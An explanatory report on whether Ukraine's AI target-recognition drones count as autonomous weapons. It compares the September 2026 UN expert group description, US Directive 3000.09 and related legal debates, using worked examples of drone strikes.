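# Whether Ukraine's automated target recognition makes its drones autonomous weapons

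## How Ukrainian drones came to recognise targets, and what depends on the label

Automated target recognition is software that finds objects in sensor data and labels them as a type of target, such as a tank or a soldier. Armed forces have long known about the idea, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukrainian engineers began fitting such software to small, cheap, expendable drones, along with software that steers a drone into its target without a pilot. People disagree about whether that makes the drones autonomous weapons, partly because they define the term differently. Most of the argument relies on three standards: a description that states agreed in United Nations talks in September 2026, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and a family of proposals known as meaningful human control. All three depend on how much of an attack a person still carries out,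 so this section starts with an attack in which people do everything.

### A strike flown by hand

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small attack drone, usually with four propellers, that a pilot flies by watching its video feed. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making about 4.5 million a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who spent six months with a drone team in the Donbas, describes how the team carried out a strike in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. When a request came in, the pilot put on goggles that showed the picture from the drone's front camera and flew towards the target, often several kilometres away, without a compass or satellite positioning. A navigator, who usually had the same picture plus video from reconnaissance drones following the target, gave the pilot directions. The pilot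 recognised the target and dived, and the drone's charge of up to 1.5 kilograms exploded on impact. In the best conditions, this took about fifteen minutes from the request.

The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most, because trees, buildings and hills come between the pilot and a drone close to the ground. Jajcay's team sometimes coped by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and hoping inertia would carry it there, but this is an unreliable way to hit something as small as a doorway.

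Russian forces also jam the drones' radio links, flooding a frequency with so much noise that the real signal cannot get through. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study that drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes two methods. Large installations disrupt signals over wide areas, while portable jammers protect a single valuable object such as a tank, out to roughly 200–300 metres. A drone flying at an assumed 100 km/h crosses that distance in seven to eleven seconds, when its pilot would be making the last corrections. CSIS also reports signal lags of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 40 km/h moves more than 20 metres.

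Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the sorties that Jajcay's team flew, and 43% hit their target. These figures come from one team, whose commanders sometimes insisted on flying where they could be almost certain of jammers. But a Ukrainian official described a similar situation in a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. The official said hit rates had fallen to 30–50% for most FPV units, and to as little as 10% for new pilots, and that jamming was the main problem.

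One remedy for jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. There is no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps the picture and control until impact. But the cable snags and stops the drone from circling or doubling back. When Jajcay wrote, a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range.

The other remedy is to put enough software on the drone for it to finish the flight without the pilot. Both sides were pursuing this by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), but early results were poor. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw". By CSIS's figures,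 Ukraine's forces started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds that the country built that year.

Those numbers are now out of date. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Reuters report from late November 2025, counted dozens of such guidance systems in Ukrainian use, some of them in thousands of drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the start of large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys well behind the front followed in 2026.

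When a jammer covers only the area around a tank, only the last few hundred metres of the flight need automating, because the pilot can still see and pick the target before the picture goes. This works less well against wide-area jamming, which may cut the link before the pilot has seen a target. Ukraine's shortage of people is another reason to automate further, and controlling drones by cable doesn't solve it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* gives the usual estimate of Russia's advantage in manpower as about three to one, and developers hope that software will let each pilot do more.

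### Four functions and three steps

Discussions of "AI targeting" conflate four software functions. CSIS treats the first three as the stages of target recognition. Detection marks part of the image as something of interest. Classification identifies its type, such as a vehicle, person or structure. Tracking follows the object from frame to frame as it or the camera moves. The fourth function, choosing the object for attack, is not part of recognition. CSIS notes that recognition software is often used in weapons that do not meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

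Classification can also be very crude. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a human, but that nobody had worked out how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Bondar partly blamed the data, most of which came from cheap analogue cameras.

Diplomats divide an attack into steps differently. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), uses three verbs: identify (recognise an object as a possible target), select (choose it for attack) and engage (attack it). The US directive bases its definition on the last two.

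In a simple strike, a pilot flies an FPV drone along a road behind the Russian lines and sees two trucks and a car. Software on the drone draws a box round each vehicle (detection), labels two of them "truck" and the third "car" (classification), and keeps the boxes on the vehicles as they drive (tracking). So far the software has only identified possible targets, and the pilot can see whether it got them right. The pilot chooses the rear truck (selection), then flips a switch that sends the drone at it (engagement). When the drone is 250 metres away, a jammer cuts off the pilot's video, but the drone completes the attack the pilot started and hits the truck.

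In a variant of this case, the pilot marks a stretch of the road on a map before launch and sets the target type to "truck", and the drone loses its link before any vehicle appears. It finds the same three vehicles and hits the same truck, perhaps with the same recognition software. But nobody on the Ukrainian side chose that truck or saw it before the drone struck.

Tracking is the function most likely to mislead, because it happens both before and after a target is selected. Before selection, it helps a person or a machine keep an eye on candidates. Afterwards, it lets the drone follow the target that the person or machine has chosen. A report that a drone "tracks targets autonomously" is therefore consistent with either version of the strike on the road.

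Ukraine has three kinds of target recognition tools. Marking software labels vehicles and people in drone video, and a person does the rest. Lock-on, also called last-mile targeting, keeps a drone flying at an object that a person has picked on screen, even after the radio link fails. In search by target type, a person sets an area and a kind of target, and the machine chooses the individual object to attack.

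The press and the manufacturers seldom keep these apart. Axe's article has "autonomous attack drones" in its subtitle, but the function it describes is lock-on, which steers the drone to the target when the operator loses contact. CSIS says that one widely used lock-on module makes an FPV drone a "semiautonomous weapons system", then refers to a "fully autonomous strike" in the same case study, although the pilot has picked the target in both. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS wrote, and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for anything without a crew. Bondar also suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI. The strong claims may still be true, but the phrase "AI drone" doesn't show who or what performed each step, so readers have to check that for each tool.

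### What hangs on the label

No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as a category. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Its expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the group's chair in a session transcribed by the United Nations. The treaty's Review Conference could have turned that work into negotiations in November, but did not. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

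Calling a drone an autonomous weapon does not make it illegal, and international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers every strike whether or not the drone is called one. That law protects people who take no part in the fighting, or no longer do, and, as *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* puts it, the right to choose means and methods of warfare is "not unlimited". Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack fighters and military objects but never civilians or civilian objects. A related rule forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. Proportionality rules out an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to check that the target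 is lawful, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be. Forces also may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot flying a drone by hand can break any of these rules. When recognition software marks a target as a "person", that label is not enough to tell whether an attack would comply with any of them.

States that are party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must also review new weapons. Article 36 requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds it. Ukraine is a party, but the United States is not. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The ICRC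 advises states to begin the review at the earliest possible stage and finish it before using the weapon. States can decide how to carry it out. According to an older ICRC page, *Review of new weapons*, only a few countries were known to have a formal procedure.

Article 36 applies to all new weapons, whether or not they are labelled autonomous, but the label changes what reviewers have to ask. For a hand-flown drone, they can assume that a pilot will judge each target, but if the drone chooses its own targets, they have to find out whether its software can do so lawfully in fog, with a bad camera and against an enemy who uses decoys. Their answer may also soon be out of date. CSIS describes Ukrainian developers repeatedly retraining their models as the Russians change their camouflage, and Article 36 doesn't specify when a retrained model counts as a new weapon.

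The label has a more direct effect in the American system. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most weapons it classes as autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, generally do not need this approval. The directive has no force in Ukraine, but it is relevant there because it provides a detailed definition that a large military uses.

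The label would matter most under a treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through the duties in the draft report of July 2026. These included a ban on using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, specific measures to secure human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and changing conditions. Løvold calls the version the group adopted in September "heavily watered-down", so the draft shows what duties states have considered but is no guide to what they will accept. The ICRC wanted to add a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. If states agreed to that prohibition, a drone that picked out a soldier by itself would be unlawful wherever the treaty applied, while one that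 hit the same soldier because a pilot had clicked on him might fall outside the treaty altogether.

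## The United Nations description of a lethal autonomous weapon

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to state which weapons it covers, and diplomats already have an agreed starting point in paragraph 25 of the report of 4 September 2026. The paragraph has an opening sentence and three sub-paragraphs, (a) to (c). Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, quotes the opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). According to that sentence, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together", and the whole is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

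Sub-paragraph (a) sets out how much people can decide beforehand without taking a weapon out of the description. Its first sentence says a weapon still counts if people have only fixed "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", for instance by programming it, and its second says it does not count if the people "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or specific group of targets. This wording comes from versions that delegates read aloud in the last week of the talks, while they were still amending it, so the adopted text may differ in detail. However, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the same two sentences on 4 September, a few hours before adoption. Sub-paragraph (b) keeps a weapon in the description even when someone uses it without killing anybody, for example to destroy a vehicle. Sub-paragraph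 (c) leaves states free to agree on something different later.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains that week's arguments in automatic transcripts, which the UN does not treat as official records. The transcripts need to be read carefully because the software often transcribes LAWS, the usual abbreviation for these weapons, as "loss", and at least twice transcribes "lethal force" as "little force".

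### How the wording changed

The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) issued many versions of the rolling text from 2024 onwards. The table compares the December 2025 version with the wording before delegates in summer 2026 and with the outcome.

| | December 2025 | June–August 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes up the system | "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | weapons and components "operating together" |
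| Ability | "can identify, select, and engage" | "can identify, select and engage" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| Killing, in the opening sentence | not mentioned | not mentioned | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Absence of a person | no intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | no intervention by a human operating the system | no intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
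| Person sets target parameters | weapon stays in | weapon stays in | weapon stays in |
| Person determines the specific target or group | no provision | weapon is out | weapon is out |

The last row shows the most important change. In December, if a person had picked a weapon's target, the only way to exclude the weapon from the description was to argue that it had not selected the target itself. By June, the text included a sentence expressly excluding such weapons. On 31 August, Türkiye's delegate called that sentence "dear to our heart", while Ireland's called it a loophole that could let problematic systems slip through.

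The chair replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together" because too many delegations were unsure what the original phrase meant. The United Kingdom complained that it had no understood definition, and Israel found it ambiguous and potentially too broad. Mexico had wanted to keep it because it made clear that the parts of a system need not be in one physical body. The chair explained that "operate together" conveyed the same meaning in simpler language that delegations were less likely to interpret differently. Brazil and Pakistan accepted the new words on the understanding that they still covered systems with parts in different places.

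Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Designers normally build functional integration into a weapon, as they do with the launcher a missile needs to fire. Components can operate together much more loosely. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording would have excluded the station. Sari also considers a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons in which one node finds a target, another validates it and another strikes, with the roles changing between attacks. Nobody could be sure in advance which combination was the autonomous weapon. Sari thinks the word "capable" widens the description further. Read literally, it might cover a sensor merely because the sensor could contribute to such an attack, and states might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. Sari does not think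 this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether anyone intended it.

The chair's explanation came six weeks before Sari's post and does not address the network case. The wording somewhat limits which networks count, because the combination must be capable of all three steps. A camera on a hill is therefore not an autonomous weapon by itself. Australia also told the meeting that it did not read the text as aimed at decision support systems that pass information to an autonomous weapon, although it was referring to the older phrase. It remains unclear where a combination ends. This hardly matters for a single drone that carries its own camera, software and explosive, but it does matter when a reconnaissance drone finds a vehicle and passes the target to a strike drone, because the two may perform all three steps together even though neither does so alone.

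### Capability, not purpose

The chair's draft of 31 August dropped the earlier "can" and described components that "operate together to identify, select and engage" a target. Ireland warned that readers might take this as referring to the designers' intent. The United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and Pakistan all asked for "can" or something like it, while Israel and Greece preferred the draft as it stood. India, which had proposed "designed to", thought the new wording was a neat compromise between the two camps.

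China wanted a much narrower text, covering only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device for lighting up or marking targets on a battlefield. Such a device could hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but China did not want to treat it as a lethal weapon. The chair responded with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found was also very effective against tanks. Weapons are often used for purposes they were not designed for, and a designer's intentions are hard to establish.

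China lost this argument. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record on 4 September that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function counts, and the chair noted that the group had considered but not adopted proposals of that kind.

A capability test suits small drones because a software update can give a drone a function that the airframe's builders never intended. But the test is harder for outsiders to apply, because footage of a strike can sometimes show what the drone did, but not what its software could have done in another mode.

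The reference to loss of life came out of another long dispute. The United States, South Korea, Israel and Greece supported adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. Panama's delegate objected that the law of armed conflict does not define the term, and asked whether the description would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb but did not kill them. As compromises, Switzerland offered "force" and Brazil offered "physical force", while Russia preferred "lethal consequences". The chair resisted any wording that made a particular result a condition, because nobody can know the result until the weapon has been used.

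The adopted phrase mentions loss of life, but the words "capable of" make the test whether the weapon can kill in this way. Under (b), it therefore doesn't matter if a given strike only wrecks an empty truck. An FPV drone with an explosive charge plainly meets this test. The phrase probably excludes systems that cannot kill directly, such as the cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons that Belgium had wanted to keep in.

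### Three verbs and an absent operator

The description covers only systems capable of all three of "identifying, selecting, and engaging" targets. It therefore excludes a system that can recognise and attack targets but cannot choose among them.

Whether a weapon fits this description depends a good deal on what counts as choosing a target. Sari (2026) argues in a separate working paper that target selection, as armed forces understand it, is a process of several stages. They start with a pool of candidates and progressively narrow it using operational, legal and other criteria. On this account, even a truly autonomous weapon does not do all of the identifying and selecting, because people have done part of the narrowing before it sets off. Sari also describes how delegates disagreed over whether to read "identify" and "select" inclusively or narrowly.

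Under the first sentence of (a), a weapon still counts as selecting its target when people have specified the kind of target or what it looks like. If any human narrowing of the targets were enough to exclude a weapon, the description would cover almost no weapons, because somebody always decides roughly where a drone should go and what it is for.

The phrase "without intervention by a human being operating the system" is the least explained. A supervisor who could stop an attack but lets it happen has not intervened in any ordinary sense. Since the test is what the system can do, a stop button does not seem to exclude a weapon from the description. Some states evidently feared this. Czechia asked for care that the text not automatically cover air defences and the active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming fire, which have to react under strict time limits. Türkiye had the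 same worry about systems that operate "under continuous human oversight". The December draft allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later, and (c) at least keeps the whole description open to revision.

### Who picked the target

The "specific group of targets" falls between a type of target that a person names and a single vehicle that a person picks out. Delegates debated the order of those words at length. The ICRC, which had called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it, wanted "a group of specific targets", and several states agreed. Bangladesh's delegate explained that if only the group has to be specific, the machine can pick individual targets within it, whereas if the targets have to be specific, a person must have chosen each one.

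The chair had chosen the other order deliberately. If every member of the group had to be an individual target, the word "group" would add nothing, and the text might as well read "specific target or targets". Pakistan, Mexico and Austria would have been happy with that wording. Under the chair's version, a weapon apparently falls outside the description even if the machine, rather than a person, chooses which member of a group to hit.

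How widely this applies depends on what counts as a group. Norway's delegate gave an interpretation on 1 September, after the chair's explanations and long talks in the break, according to the United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, a single enemy vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because its members share a place and a time, even if nobody has singled out any one tank. The general category of "enemy vehicles" is neither a specific target nor a specific group.

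On 4 September the chair recorded a similar understanding on behalf of the group. The phrase refers to a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they identified. It does not refer to a category or class of targets. If the system itself determines which objects within a category to identify, select and engage, the first sentence applies and the description still covers the weapon.

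Norway also gave a harder example, in which an operator has singled out three enemy fighters, one by one, in different parts of the battlefield. Norway thought a weapon sent after all three would still count as autonomous, because they are neither one target nor one group. That seems odd, since the operator has decided more here than in the convoy example. The three fighters could well fit the chair's formula of a grouping that people have determined, so the two readings may differ here.

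Brazil and Ireland worried instead that the operator's original judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. The chair tried to address this by requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Singapore replied that nobody who fires a missile or torpedo at a moving target knows exactly when it will strike, and India made the same point about cruise missiles. China recalled that since the First World War armies have had weapons that their victims set off, with no operator choosing the moment. Türkiye's delegate explained that a second condition makes it harder for a weapon to fall outside the description, so a fire-and-forget missile would suddenly become an autonomous weapon even if a person had picked its target. Nigeria and Belgium disliked the addition for the opposite reason, fearing that it would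 let more weapons fall outside the description.

States then proposed better wordings. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil, Ukraine and many others could support. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Singapore proposed requiring personnel only to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil objected that this missed the point, which was to prevent a weapon from falling outside the description merely because someone had named its target when the conditions of the strike were unknown. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair was "still doing some thinking" about the paragraph and asked delegates to leave it alone. The understandings that the chair recorded the next day cover who determined the target but do not address timing. It is safest to treat the delay between a person's decision and the strike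 as a separate, less settled matter.

### What the paragraph commits states to

Every delegation in the room agreed to paragraph 25, but it has no legal force. The chair repeatedly called it a "working characterization". In a statement for the record on 4 September, Türkiye said it understood the paragraph as a description that does not prejudge later understandings, and the report as a whole as creating no new legal obligations. It took "must" in the report to reflect only duties that each state already has, and pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

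France and Portugal shared Türkiye's view of the text's status. The day before, France, which wanted the report adopted, had reminded other delegates that the report was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal's delegate added that they were not codifying or developing international law either. CCW members disagree far more about what Türkiye said should happen next.

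In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also calls the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, even though the text does not fully reflect the progress that states had made.

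The larger military powers were more guarded when states met the following week to prepare for the Review Conference. In the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate argued that existing law applies in full and that states should decide for themselves how to keep control of their weapons. China hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" and the United Kingdom for one that could "command broad support", but neither called for a treaty. Austria called for one, and its delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the September text at the last minute. Austria thought another round of discussion would not settle anything the last week had left open.

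States now have two years to develop the instrument that the Review Conference agreed on in November. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for blocking binding rules. The new work also proceeds by consensus, so any one state can hold it up, and a state that dislikes paragraph 25 can use (c) to reopen that paragraph. Paragraph 25 is the best available guide to what a treaty might cover, but it does not legally bind Ukrainian commanders.

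### Putting the description to a drone

For any particular weapon, paragraph 25 comes down to four questions:

1. Which weapons and components work together in the attack?
2. Can that combination kill?
3. Can it identify, select and engage a target without its operator stepping in?
4. In this attack, did the people who planned it, decided on it or carried it out determine the specific target, or a specific group of targets?

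If the answer to question 2 or 3 is no, the weapon does not fit the description. If both answers are yes, the answer to question 4 determines whether it does.

In the earlier example, there are two trucks and a car on a road behind the Russian lines. If the pilot picks the rear truck on screen and the drone finishes the flight alone, a person has determined the specific target, so the attack falls outside paragraph 25 whatever else the software could have done. If the pilot marks a stretch of road before launch, sets the target type to "truck" and never sees the vehicles, the drone fits the description because "truck" is a category. In a third case, the pilot sees the three vehicles driving together, judges them to be a Russian supply convoy and tells the drone to hit any one of them. The drone selects the individual vehicle, as it did when the pilot had only named a type, but on the chair's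 understanding it falls outside the description because a person identified that particular convoy.

Questions 3 and 4 can also lead to different conclusions about the same drone. Question 3 is about what the drone can do, which stays the same until someone changes the drone, while Question 4 is about what people did in one attack. A drone with both a lock-on mode and a search mode could therefore fall outside the description in one attack and inside it in the next, with no change to its software. The chair's instruction to read the opening sentence and the sub-paragraphs as a single package does not quite resolve this. Lawyers reviewing such a drone before anyone has used it can only go by its capabilities, so they would probably have to treat it as an autonomous weapon.

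The time between the pilot's choice of target and the strike may also matter, if a treaty includes Brazil's concern. A drone that hits the truck ten seconds after the pilot picked it strikes in much the same circumstances that the pilot saw. If it loses the convoy behind a wood and finds it again twenty minutes later, the vehicles may have stopped in a village that wasn't part of the scene when the pilot made the decision.

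## The United States definition in Directive 3000.09

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the offices, armed services and commands of the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Paragraph 25 is not binding on anyone. The directive does not bind Ukraine, but it is still useful for comparison because it defines several terms that paragraph 25 leaves open, including "target selection", and attaches practical consequences to them.

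### The versions since 2012

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required senior officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The department amended the text in May 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023, after its ten-year term expired.

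Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, called the 2023 version the first major policy update since then in *NOTEWORTHY*. Garamone (2023), in the official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote that the core had not changed, and the details mostly support this. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a full-page flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took over the chairman's role in the approvals. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version also shortened "human operator" to "operator", but this makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

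As of March 2026, the directive had last been revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, the day before the United Nations group adopted paragraph 25. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would limit them if the new text shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

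In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a new text; if not, the 2023 version remains in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so they should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

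### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Target selection means "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

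The last two words of that definition matter because a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify things. It may find, track and identify *potential* targets, point them out to an operator, rank the targets an operator has selected, determine when to fire, and steer itself to the target at the end. It stays semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control of the decision about which targets to attack, so a weapon can contain a great deal of software without being autonomous. By letting the weapon determine when to fire, American policy was far from the chair's abandoned proposal in Geneva, which would have required people to determine "the moment of engagement".

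A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of targets does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. The chair of the United Nations group recorded almost the same understanding in September, so a particular convoy counts as a group under both texts, but trucks in general do not.

The directive also has a category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon malfunctions. The directive is therefore explicit that a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can stop it, a point readers have to infer from paragraph 25.

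The difference between supervising and selecting can depend on what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose a drone finds a truck and shows it to its operator. If the drone attacks after five seconds unless the operator presses "stop", it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If it attacks only after the operator presses "yes", the operator has selected the target and the drone is semi-autonomous. Both drones could have the same camera, recognition software and picture on the screen. If jamming cuts the link, the drone waiting for a "yes" cannot attack, while the other one attacks and nobody can stop it.

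The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided and wire-guided weapons. An FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact would probably be excluded too, because it closely resembles a wire-guided munition, especially if the pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable. A reconnaissance drone that carries no weapon is an unarmed platform, so the directive does not cover it, no matter how good its recognition software is.

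### Missiles that find the target after launch

The semi-autonomous class also includes some weapons that look rather autonomous in flight. Many guided missiles have a seeker, a sensor that finds the target and steers the missile towards it. After launching a "fire and forget" missile, the crew has nothing more to do. With lock-on after launch, the seeker switches on only after the missile has left, then homes in on a suitable object within its view, which the directive calls the "acquisition basket". If two similar tanks are in view, the seeker may be unable to distinguish the one the operator chose.

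Such a missile remains semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, has no targets in view except those an operator has selected.

An invented example shows how procedures can do this. An operator sees a tank on reconnaissance video and launches a missile whose seeker will switch on 60 seconds later and search within 400 metres of the tank's position at launch. Vehicles in this terrain can travel at up to 18 km/h, or 5 metres a second, so the tank can move at most 300 metres and will still be inside the search area. Another vehicle could reach the area in that time only if it started within 700 metres of the tank's position at launch. If the operator has checked that far out and found no other vehicles, the seeker will detect only the intended tank.

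If the flight takes ten minutes instead, the tank could be 3 kilometres away, well outside the circle, and another vehicle that started up to 3.4 kilometres away could be inside it. The operator's choice then no longer reliably determines what the missile hits, even though the missile, its software and the procedure are the same.

Suppose the flight takes 60 seconds again, but three similar vehicles are inside the circle and the operator selected only one of them. If the seeker is equally likely to pick any of the three, the chance of hitting the selected vehicle is one in three. A crew that knew about the other two could hardly claim it intended the missile to engage only the selected one. If the operator had instead selected all three as a particular convoy, any vehicle the missile hit would belong to the selected group, and the weapon would be semi-autonomous.

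A weakness of the clause is that "maximize" sets no threshold. A crew that did everything it could to keep other vehicles out of view would meet the literal wording, even if it still expected to find one there half the time. The requirement that the weapon be intended to engage only selected targets suggests a stricter reading, but the directive gives no minimum probability.

### Intention, capability and a drone with two modes

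The directive classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous because of how its users intend to use it, even though the missile can physically hit a tank that nobody selected. Paragraph 25 instead starts from what a system is "capable of".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do. A drone that can search for its own targets, but whose owners intend to use it only against targets a pilot has picked, therefore seems to fit both definitions. Other parts of the directive help resolve this overlap.

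Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval for autonomous weapons, "including weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". For example, a drone might have a manual mode, in which the pilot picks an object on the screen and the drone finishes the flight, and an automatic mode, in which the pilot sets an area and a target type and the drone chooses the object. If the department intends to use both modes, it has to review the drone as an autonomous weapon, even if crews mostly use manual mode.

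If the department intends to use only the manual mode, the weapon can skip senior review, because the flowchart exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and they should do so before development and again before fielding. Commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval. An officer who turned on the automatic mode without permission would break the directive, even if the attack was lawful.

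The table compares the results with those from paragraph 25, using the trucks on the road behind the Russian lines.

| Drone and attack | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode only; pilot picks the truck | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside |
| Both modes intended for use; pilot picks the truck | Autonomous, senior review | Outside for this attack |
| Both modes intended for use; drone picks a truck | Autonomous, senior review | Inside |
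| Automatic mode present but not intended for use; pilot picks the truck | Probably semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside for this attack, but the capability is there |

Neither standard is always stricter. The directive is broader in the second case because it classifies the weapon as a whole, while under paragraph 25 it also matters who picked the target in a particular attack. The directive is more lenient in the last case because the result of a paragraph 25 review, if done before anyone had used the drone, would depend on the drone's capability.

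The intention test is also harder to apply to another country's weapons. The Pentagon can check its own records for how it intends to use a drone. Outsiders assessing a Ukrainian drone must rely mostly on manufacturers' claims, interviews and footage, and a company that sells a search function may not know whether a given brigade allows its use.

### Human judgement and the senior review

Designers of every weapon the directive covers, autonomous or not, must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 United States government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

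In a separate note on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgement requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The person does not have to steer the weapon or approve each target. A commander who sends a drone to hunt trucks on a particular road for twenty minutes, knowing what else uses that road, might therefore meet the requirement without seeing any of the trucks. The drone would be an autonomous weapon under appropriate human judgement, which the directive allows.

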